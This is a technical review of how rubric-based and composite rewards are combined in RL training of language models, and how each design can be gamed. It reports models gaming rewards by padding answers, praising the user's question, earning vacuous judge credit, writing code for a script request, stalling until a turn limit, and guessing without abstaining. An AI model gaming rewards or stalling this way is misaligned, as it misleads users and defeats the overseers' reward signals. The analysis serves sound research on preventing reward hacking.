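Suppose a group has three criteria and the model meets them independently with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. The model earns the group's reward only if it meets all three, which has probability p₁p₂p₃. The derivative with respect to p₃ is p₁p₂, so the gain from improving on one criterion is proportional to the probability that the model meets the others. The table uses probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. Its last two columns show how fast the expected reward rises with each probability, as a share of the group's weight. The weighted sum assumes equal weights.

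| Criterion | Chance of meeting it | Weighted sum | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| First easy one | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |
| Second easy one | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |
| Hard one | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |

Raising the hard criterion's chance of being met from 0.2 to 0.3 now adds 0.081 of the group's weight, while the same improvement in an easy criterion adds 0.018. Under the weighted sum, both add 0.033.

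The incentive is weak when the model is bad at the whole group. If all three chances are 0.2, improving any one of them raises the expected reward by only 0.04 times the improvement. An answer that already fails a group also can't lose any more reward on that group, which may be why deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward so little even with grouped criteria.

ProRubric also rewrites each group as a short description with a failure clause, a condition that cancels the group's credit whatever else the answer contains. In the car accident example, the group for recognizing an emergency has a weight of 59 and fails if the answer doesn't recommend urgent medical evaluation. An answer that omits that recommendation now loses 25 percent of the reward, but because the groups are still summed, it can collect the other 75 percent.

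The judge reads the description and returns one verdict for the whole group. The product in the formula describes what the judge should do, and no program calculates it from separate verdicts.

### Which changes helped

The study trained Qwen3-4B with several versions of the reward. "Grouped, same wording" keeps the criteria word for word and changes only how the judge scores them. "One overall score" shows the judge the full checklist and asks for a single score from 1 to 10, which *Rubrics as Rewards* calls implicit aggregation.

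| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, strong KL penalty | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| Grouped, same wording | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| One overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
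| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric, partial credit in each group | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric, one group for everything | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |

ProRubric scored 10.8 points higher on appropriateness than the weighted sum, with no loss of coverage. With the 8B model, it scored 45.8, compared with 29.5 for the weighted sum. Both scores are still well below the untrained models' 54.1 and 62.5. On the fever question, ProRubric's answer was about half as long and met both criteria.

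All-or-nothing groups were no better than groups with partial credit or a single overall score, so the study doesn't claim that strict conjunction is the best rule. In every successful version, the judge avoids scoring criteria separately and adding up the scores. Grouping can also go too far. In the version with one group, all eight answers got the same reward in about two thirds of the sampled sets, which leaves GRPO nothing to learn from those sets.

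The new weights tripled the value of critical criteria, set formatting and duplicates to zero, and gave needless tests a small penalty. Appropriateness didn't improve, but critical criteria were only 13.5 percent of the total. If all criteria had started with equal weights and none fell into two of these categories, the new weights would have raised the critical share to only about 38 percent, leaving most of the reward for other criteria.

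A KL penalty discourages a model from drifting from its original behaviour. A strong penalty restored most of the weighted-sum model's appropriateness but also removed most of the gain in coverage, because the model had mainly stopped changing. At a weaker setting, ProRubric scored 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage, while the weighted sum scored 27.9 and 27.7. The decision to focus on settings where the model still learned was made only after the results were known. The advance prediction was that ProRubric would lead by at least 5 points under the strongest penalty, but it led by 4.3.

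Halving the length limit made the answers 42 percent shorter but barely changed appropriateness, which is good evidence that trimming answers isn't enough. Length may still be part of the problem, because the shorter answers were more than twice as long as the untrained model's. When both models had to stay within 2,048 tokens, a judge with no rubric preferred ProRubric to the weighted sum in 83 percent of the medical pairs it decided.

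The training data wasn't the cause either. The study also trained Qwen3-4B to imitate answers from RubricHub, each the highest-scoring of six under its rubric. That model scored 66.3 on appropriateness, higher than the untrained model, and had about the same coverage as ProRubric. At 8B, however, imitation lowered the score on a test of graduate-level science questions by 12 points, while both kinds of rubric training raised it by about seven.

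### Errors by the judge

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier study from Scale AI (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), explains the same kind of failure differently. It blames judges that give credit for criteria an answer doesn't meet, and rubrics that leave out important faults.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science rubrics, once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models then checked the judges' verdicts. On medical answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 83 percent of criteria and the stronger judge on 92 percent.

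Every 25 training steps, the team looked at the criteria the judge had just started crediting. The exploitation rate is the share of that new credit, by weight, that all three panel members reject. Requiring all three to reject it makes the estimate cautious.

| Training | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

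By the end of medical training with the weak judge, the panel considered about two thirds of the model's newly earned credit wrong. In larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the model trained with the strong judge kept nearly all of its gain.

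The team sorted 53,447 wrong credits by cause. The largest group, at 36 percent, was errors they call partial compound, where a criterion asks for several things and the judge gives full credit for only some of them. For example, a criterion might require a recommendation and the reason for it, and the judge might accept the recommendation alone. In other cases the judge inferred a statement the answer never made, or accepted a related topic in place of the exact claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of errors was nearly the same.

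*MetaRubric* (2026) describes a similar failure, which it calls vacuous credit. Judges gave high scores on medical criteria even when the answer lacked the required information or action. Combining explicit checks for that content with adaptive rubrics improved results over training with fixed rubrics.

### Criteria the rubric leaves out

Training with a stronger judge did not fix every problem. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model from the strong-judge run with the same model before training. A panel of three models preferred the trained version on 85.8 percent of questions when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained version on 78.4 percent when not given it.

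On a scale of 1 to 7, the trained model's score rose by 1.07 points for completeness but fell by 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness. Its overall score fell by 1.02.

The rubrics may explain why. About 90 percent of their weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Less than 9 percent depended on being correct or leaving something out. During training, the share of presence criteria the model met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of correctness and omission criteria it met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. Listing every way an answer could mislead or ramble is much harder than listing what it should mention.

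Mahmoud and colleagues present this as a correlation. They trained each version only once and did not change the rubrics to see whether the behaviour changed. As next steps, they suggest reweighting the criteria or adding ones aimed at specific faults.

### Comparing the explanations

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tried both steps. Reweighting failed, as the table above shows. Adding one criterion, for answering the question, staying in scope and suiting the asker, raised appropriateness under the weighted sum from 26.0 to 34.2. Grouping the original criteria without changing their wording raised it to 34.9, so adding the missing criterion helped about as much as changing the aggregation. ProRubric with the extra criterion reached 43.1, which suggests the two changes fix partly different problems.

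The study leaves the extra criterion out of its main method because it requires nearly the same thing as the appropriateness test. Leaving it out is a reasonable way to keep the comparison fair, but the criterion is still just as useful to a designer, because a rubric needs some penalty for burying the advice, whatever formula combines its verdicts.

Changing the aggregation gives stronger causal evidence than the Scale AI correlations because the questions, criteria and training judge stayed the same. Appropriateness recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points it had lost, and GPT-5.6-luna scored the grouped version higher than the weighted sum, 22.4 to 14.4. However, grouping changes both the arithmetic and the question put to the judge. A judge that considers several criteria together may notice padding that it would miss when checking them one by one.

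Something other than the sum across groups must account for much of the remaining 17-point loss, although the study attributes the loss largely to that sum. In the study's own results, the version with one group and the version with one overall score have no separate items left to add up, yet they scored 36.9 and 36.7, almost the same as ProRubric.

Judge error is a plausible explanation that the study didn't test directly. The study varied the judge used for evaluation but trained every model against Doubao-mini. A related judge, Doubao-lite, passed physician criteria that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed in 27.5 percent of cases before training and about 45 percent after it. This increase would be expected if the model had learned to satisfy judges from the Doubao family. A direct test would be to train a model with the weighted sum and a much stronger judge, then measure appropriateness.

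The two explanations also interact. A lenient judge makes it even easier to get credit for easy criteria, and the weighted sum counts them at full weight. Grouping depends on a judge that can check whether several requirements hold together, which is where Mahmoud and colleagues found the most errors. A weak judge could pass a group with its vital item missing and award the whole group's weight.

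### Dropping criteria at random

A simpler remedy is to vary the checklist from step to step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random share of the criteria each time it scores the answers to a question, always keeping at least three. It uses the same shortened list for all of those answers, so GRPO can still compare them. A stock phrase that satisfies one easy criterion then earns credit at only some steps.

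Averaged over many steps, each criterion keeps the same relative value, at least before GRPO rescales the rewards. Dropout therefore makes the incentive to satisfy an easy criterion less steady but doesn't remove it. Yang and colleagues suggest, as an intuition, that this noise slows the learning of tricks that depend on a single criterion more than it slows broad improvement.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, then had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, score their answers to test questions. The table shows Claude's average scores for the 8-billion-parameter model late in training, between steps 400 and 600.

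| Training | HealthBench-Hard | ResearchQA (science) |
|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 28.2 | 50.4 |
| About 30% of criteria dropped | 29.2 | 56.8 |
| About 50% of criteria dropped | 30.1 | 57.4 |

Dropout barely changed the best score each model reached on HealthBench-Hard. It helped by making scores decline less afterwards, but on the science questions all three models still fell by more than 16 points from their peaks. Dropping 60 percent of medical criteria did worse than dropping none, as did a method that gives more weight to criteria on which the answers to a question differ.

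Dropout is less effective when criteria are near-duplicates. If three criteria restate one requirement and each has a 50 percent chance of removal, dropout removes all three only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried grouping criteria with similar wording and dropping whole groups. This raised the largest model's score by 0.8 points on HealthBench-Hard and 1.5 on ResearchQA.

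The medical gains are small and may be due to chance, since the experiment ran most settings only once. With the 4-billion-parameter model, 50 percent dropout scored 26.2 on the medical test in one run and 23.1 in another, while the full rubric scored 23.2. The science result at 8 billion parameters is harder to attribute to chance, but it also comes from single runs.

### Criteria that depend on other criteria

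A rubric can also state which criteria make sense only if another one holds. An answer shouldn't get full credit for using evidence well if its facts are wrong, for example. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, draw these links as a graph and reduce the credit for a criterion when its prerequisite looks doubtful. For a criterion with one prerequisite, the adjusted score is

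adjusted score = judge's score × (h + (1 − h) × λ)

Here h is the estimated chance that the prerequisite holds, and λ is the share of credit the criterion keeps if it doesn't. Lv and colleagues set λ to 0.6 for a weak prerequisite and 0.2 for a strong one. Suppose the judge gives a criterion 0.9, and its strong prerequisite has a 0.3 chance of holding. The criterion counts for 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.40, whereas a weighted sum would count the full 0.9.

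They compared this method, GEAR, with a plain sum and with hard gating, which cancels all dependent credit when a prerequisite fails. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 62.9 on 500 HealthBench questions after training with GEAR, 56.7 with the sum and 54.6 with hard gating. Randomly rearranging GEAR's links lowered its score to 55.8, so the benefit depends on having the right links. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of answers, people preferred GEAR to the sum in 73 percent of the pairs that weren't ties.

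Hard gating did worse than a plain sum here, while ProRubric's all-or-nothing groups did better than a plain sum. Part of the difference may come from how each method handles a mistaken verdict. With hard gating, a wrong verdict on a prerequisite automatically cancels credit the answer deserved elsewhere. ProRubric's judge gives one verdict on the whole group, so it never has to judge the prerequisite separately. The studies also measured different things. Lv and colleagues scored the models mainly on rubrics, and a model can improve on those while its advice gets worse.

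## Vetoes, safety thresholds and saturating rewards

Lv and colleagues' hard gate did worse than a plain sum, but designers still add jumps and caps on purpose. Vetoes and safety thresholds are meant to stop easy points from making up for a serious failure. A cap is meant to stop training from pushing a measure past the point where it is useful.

### Llama 2's safety switch

Meta used a safety threshold in Llama 2, its open-weight chat models of 2023. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, describe two reward models trained on human preferences, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Each scores an answer between 0 and 1, and the combined reward R uses only one of the scores:

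- R = safety score, if the prompt is flagged as risky or the safety score is below 0.15
- R = helpfulness score, otherwise

The team then applied the logit function, ln(R ÷ (1 − R)), which stretches differences near 0 and 1. They rescaled the results and subtracted a KL penalty. The table shows the formula applied to invented answers to an unflagged prompt.

| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | R | After the logit |
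|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, just below the threshold | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.14 | −1.8 |
| Equally helpful, just above it | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2.2 |
| Slightly less helpful, very safe | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.7 |
| Unhelpful and unsafe | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.14 | −1.8 |
| Polite refusal | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −2.9 |

A helpful answer's reward rises sharply when its safety score reaches 0.15, but further safety adds nothing. If two answers above the threshold are equally helpful, the reward doesn't favor the less safe one. Where safety and helpfulness conflict, though, the most helpful answer that scores at least 0.15 for safety gets the highest reward, even if a much safer answer is almost as helpful.

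The last two rows show a worse problem. An unhelpful answer loses reward when it becomes safe enough to cross the threshold, so a polite refusal scores below an unsafe answer that is just as unhelpful. The driving rewards that ranked a crash above a parked car had the same kind of fault.

These are predictions from the formula, not measured behaviour. The flag also limits the harm, because on the riskiest prompts only the safety score counts. But only 55 percent of the unsafe answers in Meta's safety test set scored below the 0.15 threshold, although 89 percent of the answers below it were unsafe. On an unflagged prompt, the other 45 percent of unsafe answers would be scored on helpfulness alone.

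### Vetoes on known tricks

A veto can also target a trick that the model has learned. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with a bank of more than 10,000 rubrics. In early runs, the model learned to praise the user's question and to call its own answer thorough. The team wrote a rubric to detect such tricks and gave it a veto, so an answer that fails it loses credit on every other dimension. They also added a saturation rule, which reduces the reward for further improvement on a dimension once its score passes a threshold.

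They report an average gain of 5.2 points on open-ended benchmarks with no loss of general ability. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) retested the released model and found that it improved on several open-ended benchmarks but got worse at following precise instructions, as measured by IFEval and IFBench. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the veto or the saturation rule.

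A later experiment does isolate a veto. *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) adds anti-hacking checks to the rubric while the model trains. For each prompt, a judge compares the model's highest-scoring answer with a reference answer that GPT-4.1 wrote in advance. If the model's answer earned credit through a trick, the judge rewrites the criterion or adds a check against the trick. Otherwise, it looks for a real difference in quality and turns it into a sharper criterion.

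In one case, a user asked for a sports broadcast script, but the rubric required only that the answer be a script. The model wrote Python code. CARE added a requirement that the script be for a sports broadcast.

The reward is

R = (share of all criteria met) × s₁ × s₂ × …

where each s is 1 if the answer passes an anti-hacking check and 0 if it fails. Suppose a rubric has nine ordinary criteria and one check. An answer that meets all nine but fails the check would earn 0.9 under a plain average, and earns 0 under the veto. The grouped criteria in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* are milder, because a failure there cancels only one group's credit.

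The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Base. Arena-Hard measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to a baseline's, InfoBench measures the percentage of requirements the model meets, and FollowBench measures how many levels of added constraints it can satisfy.

| Training | Arena-Hard | InfoBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric | 2.0 | 81.2 | 2.65 |
| Checks count towards the average | 3.4 | 80.8 | 2.80 |
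| Checks have a veto | 5.3 | 82.9 | 2.91 |
| Checks have a veto, no reference answers | 4.4 | 77.4 | 2.57 |
| Full CARE, with sharper criteria too | 10.7 | 83.9 | 3.15 |

Giving the checks a veto modestly improved results on all three benchmarks. Much of the full method's lead on Arena-Hard came from sharpening the ordinary criteria.

The results without reference answers are consistent with *CARE*'s warning that a veto amplifies a badly specified constraint. Human reviewers agreed with 99.1 percent of the judge's decisions about hacking when it had a reference answer, but with 67.1 percent when it didn't. With the less reliable checks, the model did worse on InfoBench and FollowBench than with the original rubric alone.

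Even small error rates add up across several vetoes. If three checks each wrongly failed 10 percent of good answers, independently of one another, together they would cancel the reward for 27 percent of good answers. In a group of eight equally good answers, about two would lose their reward, and GRPO would give each of them an advantage of −1.73.

In a separate comparison with GPT-4.1's reference answers, the model trained on the fixed rubric peaked at around step 100 and then declined. The full method kept improving over 300 steps and ended with a win rate of 47 percent. But even a perfectly enforced veto covers only the failures that someone has written down, and the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied omitted important ones.

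### When every answer is vetoed

A veto can also remove the reward differences that GRPO learns from. If all the answers in a group fail the veto, they all earn 0, whatever their other merits. A plain sum would still give the better answers higher rewards.

If each answer passes independently with probability p, all eight answers in a group are vetoed with probability (1 − p)⁸.

| Chance that one answer passes | Chance that all eight fail |
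|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 5% | 66% |
| 1% | 92% |

Several vetoes can produce a low pass rate even if each is fairly easy to pass. A model that passes each of five independent checks half the time passes all five only 3 percent of the time, so about 78 percent of its groups would receive no reward.

If only one answer in a group of eight passes the veto, GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65 whether its score on the rest of the rubric is 0.1 or 1. The model then learns to pass the veto but not what makes a passing answer good. It can learn that when two or more answers pass with different scores.

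Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, use a veto that partly avoids the problem. They train a model to answer questions about images and divide the criteria into essential and additional ones. Before combining the scores, they stretch each criterion's scores within the group:

- If every answer is above a set threshold, the scores run from 0.5 to 1.
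- If every answer is below it, they run from 0 to 0.5.
- If the answers fall on both sides, they run from 0 to 1.

The reward is then 0 if an answer scores less than 0.5 on any essential criterion, or less than 1 on two or more.

Suppose all the answers score below the 0.5 threshold on one essential criterion, with raw scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Stretching turns these into 0, 0.25 and 0.5. The highest-scoring answer now avoids the veto if it does well enough on the other criteria, so the model can still learn from the group. If all the answers had the same low score, stretching would not separate them and the veto would cancel all their rewards.

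The same rule can veto very good answers. Suppose three answers score 0.91, 0.98 and 0.99 on each of two essential criteria. Stretching turns the 0.98 into about 0.94. The second answer is then below 1 on two essential criteria and earns 0, although it scored only 0.01 less than the best answer on each. The stretch was meant to make small differences visible, but combined with the veto it can turn them into a jump in reward. This follows from the published formula, and how often it happens depends on how closely bunched the scores are.

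The method still raised the average over 15 visual benchmarks from 73.5 to between 77.7 and 78.2, depending on the training data. Ordinary training on checkable answers reached 76.4 to 77.4. The two methods differ in several other ways, including how they check each criterion, so the comparison doesn't show how much the veto contributed.

Their choice of training questions makes vetoes more likely. They kept only questions on which at least one of eight initial answers got no credit for an essential criterion. This removes questions the model always gets right but keeps those it always gets wrong.

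### When running out of tokens beats finishing

Safety rewards for agents, models that act by calling software tools, often treat an unfinished run as a separate case. In Loye, Su and colleagues (2026), in *RUBAS*, the reward is

- −0.5 if the run hits the token limit before it finishes
- rubric score, if it finishes with some written reasoning
- rubric score − 0.6, if it finishes and the reasoning is empty

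They added the 0.6 penalty because a model might drop its reasoning altogether as a shortcut to meeting the safety criteria.

The rubric covers tool use, the arguments passed to tools, the final response and helpfulness. The share of criteria met in each dimension, p, becomes a score of 2p − 1, which runs from −1 to 1. The rubric score is a weighted average of these, so it has the same range. (The reward also has a penalty for breaking a strict criterion, which the calculations here take to be a score of −1 for that dimension.)

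A finished run with reasoning therefore scores below an unfinished one if it meets less than 25 percent of the criteria by weight, which gives it a rubric score below −0.5. A finished run with empty reasoning must meet more than 55 percent of the criteria by weight, for a rubric score above 0.1, to score higher than the unfinished run's −0.5.

For harmful requests, the weights are 3 for tool use, 0.5 for arguments, 2.5 for the response and 0 for helpfulness. The table assumes that the agent meets all the argument criteria, and that it meets either all or none of the criteria in each of tool use and the response.

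| What the agent does | With reasoning | Reasoning empty |
|---|---|---|
| Safe tool use, safe response | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Safe tool use, unsafe response | 0.17 | −0.43 |
| Unsafe tool use, safe response | 0.00 | −0.60 |
| Unsafe tool use, unsafe response | −0.83 | −1.43 |
| Runs out of tokens | −0.50 | −0.50 |

Refusing properly is still the best option by a wide margin. Running out of tokens improves the reward only for a model that would otherwise do something unsafe or leave its reasoning empty. One could defend this ranking because an agent that stalls may do less damage than one that completes a harmful task, but there is a risk that a model learns to stall before it learns to refuse.

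Under GRPO, the strength of that incentive depends on the other runs in the group. Suppose six runs in a group of eight are unsafe throughout and score −0.83, while two run out of tokens. The two unfinished runs get advantages of +1.73, so training encourages stalling. If one of the unsafe runs had been a proper refusal instead, the refusal would get +2.57 and the unfinished runs only about +0.04, which almost removes the incentive to stall.

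The incentive applies to most of the training data, because 2,000 of the 2,353 tasks are harmful requests. In a check on 100 of them, the model's runs averaged about −0.30 under rubrics written by GPT-5.1, only 0.2 above the reward for not finishing. Setting the unfinished reward below −1.6, the lowest total a finished run can get, would remove the incentive, but it would also punish a careful agent more for running slightly over the limit.

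The results don't suggest that stalling became common. On Qwen3-8B, training cut the average risk score over four safety benchmarks from 52.7 to 15.9 percent. Accuracy on a test of ordinary tool calls fell only from 83.7 to 79.5 percent, and it would have fallen far more if the model often ran out of tokens. However, that test doesn't cover harmful requests, where the incentive to stall is strongest.

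In one published example, an agent asked to free up space on a phone stalled by searching the list of apps repeatedly until it reached the turn limit. Loye and colleagues had trained this agent with a different method, DPO, on pairs of runs that the RUBAS reward had ranked best and worst. The ranking may have taught it to stall, but one example can't establish that.

### Stopping at the point where a reward stops helping

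Vetoes deal with serious failures, while caps deal with a slower problem, in which a measure that tracks quality at first becomes misleading when training pushes it too far. Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed in 2022 that quality typically rises and then falls as training maximizes the score from a learned reward model. Yang and colleagues later observed the same pattern with rubrics.

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) looked for these peaks in a composite reward. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward term measured how closely the model's wording matched a real reply, and the other measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. They judged quality by averaging several other measures of the text instead of using human ratings.

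Training on either term alone raised quality at first and then lowered it. The paper calls the term's value at peak quality its proxy point. The best pair of values differed from the two proxy points, because the terms are correlated and raising one affects the other. Choosing each cap separately can therefore put both in the wrong place.

Their method makes staying close to the original model the main objective and gives each term a target θ at its proxy point. The weight on a term changes during training:

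1. If the model's average score v on the term is below θ, the weight rises and training pushes the score up.
2. As v passes θ, the weight falls towards zero and the model gains less from going further.
3. In one version, the weight can become negative, so that training pushes the score back down to θ.

This resembles a cap, but it applies to the model's average score rather than to each answer. The model therefore has no incentive to bunch individual answers at θ, and a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. In the first section's example, capping one term moved effort to the next. Here, once the model has reached its targets, it gains by staying close to its original behaviour, which is a harmless use of the spare effort.

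This version and the simpler one, whose weight cannot go below zero, both scored higher on quality than ordinary training with fixed weights. The simpler one overshot the target for intent, and the version whose weight can go negative did slightly better by the end. Quality also held up better than with fixed weights when training ran three times as long. A third design, which maximized the terms subject to upper limits, did worse, which Moskovitz and colleagues attribute to unstable training.

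With targets 10 percent too low, the model improved faster at first but levelled off at a lower quality. When the targets were 10 percent too high, it kept optimizing the two terms past the point where they were useful, and quality suffered.

This is good evidence for a well-placed cap, but it comes from a small experiment with one old model and two reward terms. Finding the targets also requires some access to the true measure of quality. The first version of the method needed ten training runs to find them. A second version adjusted the targets during a single run, although Moskovitz and colleagues note that the search was easier because the range of plausible targets was narrow.

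*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts the method for comparison, using a single learned reward model. It repeats the search for the proxy point several times and keeps the most conservative result. This guards against overshooting, but the test with low targets suggests it may also reduce quality somewhat.

### Rewards that level off gradually

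A designer who doesn't know where the peak is can let the reward level off smoothly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists bounding and reshaping the reward among the remedies for over-optimization. One example is PAR, from *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025). It compares an answer's score r with the score of a reference answer and turns the difference into the estimated probability that a person would prefer the new answer:

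R = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r − reference))

An answer that ties with the reference earns 0.5. One that is 2 points ahead earns 0.88, one 4 points ahead 0.98, and one 6 points ahead 0.998. The first 2 points of lead add 0.38, while going from 4 to 6 adds less than 0.02. Unlike a reward with a hard cap, this one keeps increasing, so a better answer still earns more. It also keeps distinctions that clipping erased in Atari games, as long as the scores don't all fall on the flat part of the curve.

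Answers with implausibly high scores often exploit errors in the reward model. Bounding the reward limits how much the model being trained can gain from such answers, but it doesn't correct the errors. If the reward model wrongly scores flattery above honesty, a flattering answer still earns more than an honest one.

GRPO can undo part of the benefit of bounding the reward. Suppose four answers are 4, 5, 6 and 7 points ahead of the reference. Their bounded rewards all lie between 0.982 and 0.999, so an optimizer that preserved the size of differences would barely change the policy. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, their advantages are −1.64, +0.05, +0.68 and +0.91. The bound still brings the top answers closer together, but the advantages are as large overall as they would be without the bound.

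## Marking wrong answers no lower than blank ones

Under the RUBAS reward, an agent could score higher by not finishing than by finishing badly. Most tests of language models give a wrong answer and "I don't know" the same score of 0, and a right answer 1. Because the score can't fall below 0, a model that guesses loses no points if it is wrong and gains a full point if it is right.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that marking wrong answers no lower than blank ones helps explain why hallucinations, or plausible falsehoods, persist in language models. To illustrate such a falsehood, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

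If a model has probability p of being right, answering earns p on average and abstaining earns 0, so answering is better whenever p is above 0. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that abstaining is never the model's best response to this kind of marking, whatever it believes about which answers might be right, because at least one answer must have some chance of being right.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 600 of 1,000 four-option questions. The first leaves the remaining 400 blank and scores 60 percent. The second guesses at random on those 400, gets about 100 right and scores about 70 percent. Its 300 or so wrong answers don't lower its score.

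The *Nature* version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives a real example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini, but got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

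### How benchmarks grade

The 2025 paper reviews ten benchmarks that appear on popular leaderboards or have influential ones of their own. Nine mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. These nine include SWE-bench, where a software patch either passes its tests or fails, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions.

WildBench uses a language model to grade replies to real users from 1 to 10. The grading instructions assign a 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user, and a 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations. "I don't know" could therefore score below a false answer.

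Developers use benchmark scores to choose between models and training methods, though not to train the models. The basic reward for reasoning models gives no credit for abstaining either.

### A penalty that sets a threshold

Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. Abstaining still earns 0. A model with probability p of being right then expects

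p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when p, the probability of being correct, is greater than the threshold t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 at t = 0.5, 3 at t = 0.75, and 9 at t = 0.9. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2.) Giving t points for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer creates the same incentive.

Penalising wrong answers is an old idea that some school and university entrance exams have used. The proposal is new in stating the penalty in each question. The right threshold for answering depends on the use, since a false answer about a lift's weight limit does more harm than a wrong guess about an acronym. A model given the penalty can abstain unless guessing is harmless.

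The 2026 paper tests whether such marking would favour a simple remedy for hallucination. The model answers twice, checks whether its answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The table shows average scores on SimpleQA without and with this check, when the question doesn't mention the scoring.

| Model | No penalty | Penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 |
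| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 |

With a penalty of 1, the score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. GPT-5's share of wrong answers fell from 44 to 14 percent, but its accuracy score also fell. When the question stated how answers would be scored, the remedy raised every model's score at every penalty tested. With no penalty, the model had to pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

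The penalty still leaves much of a model's confidence unrewarded. With t at 0.75:

| Chance of being right | Expected score for answering | Best action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −2.60 | Abstain |
| 0.74 | −0.04 | Abstain |
| 0.76 | 0.04 | Answer |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | Answer |

A model that is 76 percent sure and one that is 99 percent sure should both answer, and neither gets any reward for telling the user how sure it is. The first will be wrong about a quarter of the time, so a user would want to check its answer.

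### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train the model to give a confidence q with every answer. Their method, RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards), uses the reward

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared part is the Brier score, a measure long used for weather forecasts. A right answer at 90 percent confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one at the same confidence earns −0.81.

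If the true chance of being right is p, the average reward simplifies to

p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero only when q equals p, so the model earns the most on average by reporting its true chance of being correct. An answer with a 0.76 chance earns 0.578 on average if the model reports 0.76, and 0.525 if it reports 0.99. With accurate reports, the average reward is p², so more reliable answers earn more on average. The reward still encourages guessing, but it also encourages the model to mark guesses as uncertain. Users can then set a threshold and hide answers below it.

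Adding a calibration score to the reward could have encouraged wrong answers, because a model can get a perfect calibration score by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and reporting zero confidence. To prevent this, the point for correctness has to be larger than the calibration score gained this way.

Suppose a scoring rule subtracts S(q, c) and a right answer earns λ points. As p rises, the average reward for an accurate report changes at the rate

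λ − [S(p, 1) − S(p, 0)]

The bracket is the extra calibration penalty for being right instead of wrong at confidence p. If it exceeds λ, a correct answer earns less than a wrong one given with the same confidence. For the Brier score, the bracket is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1, so one point for correctness is enough to prevent this.

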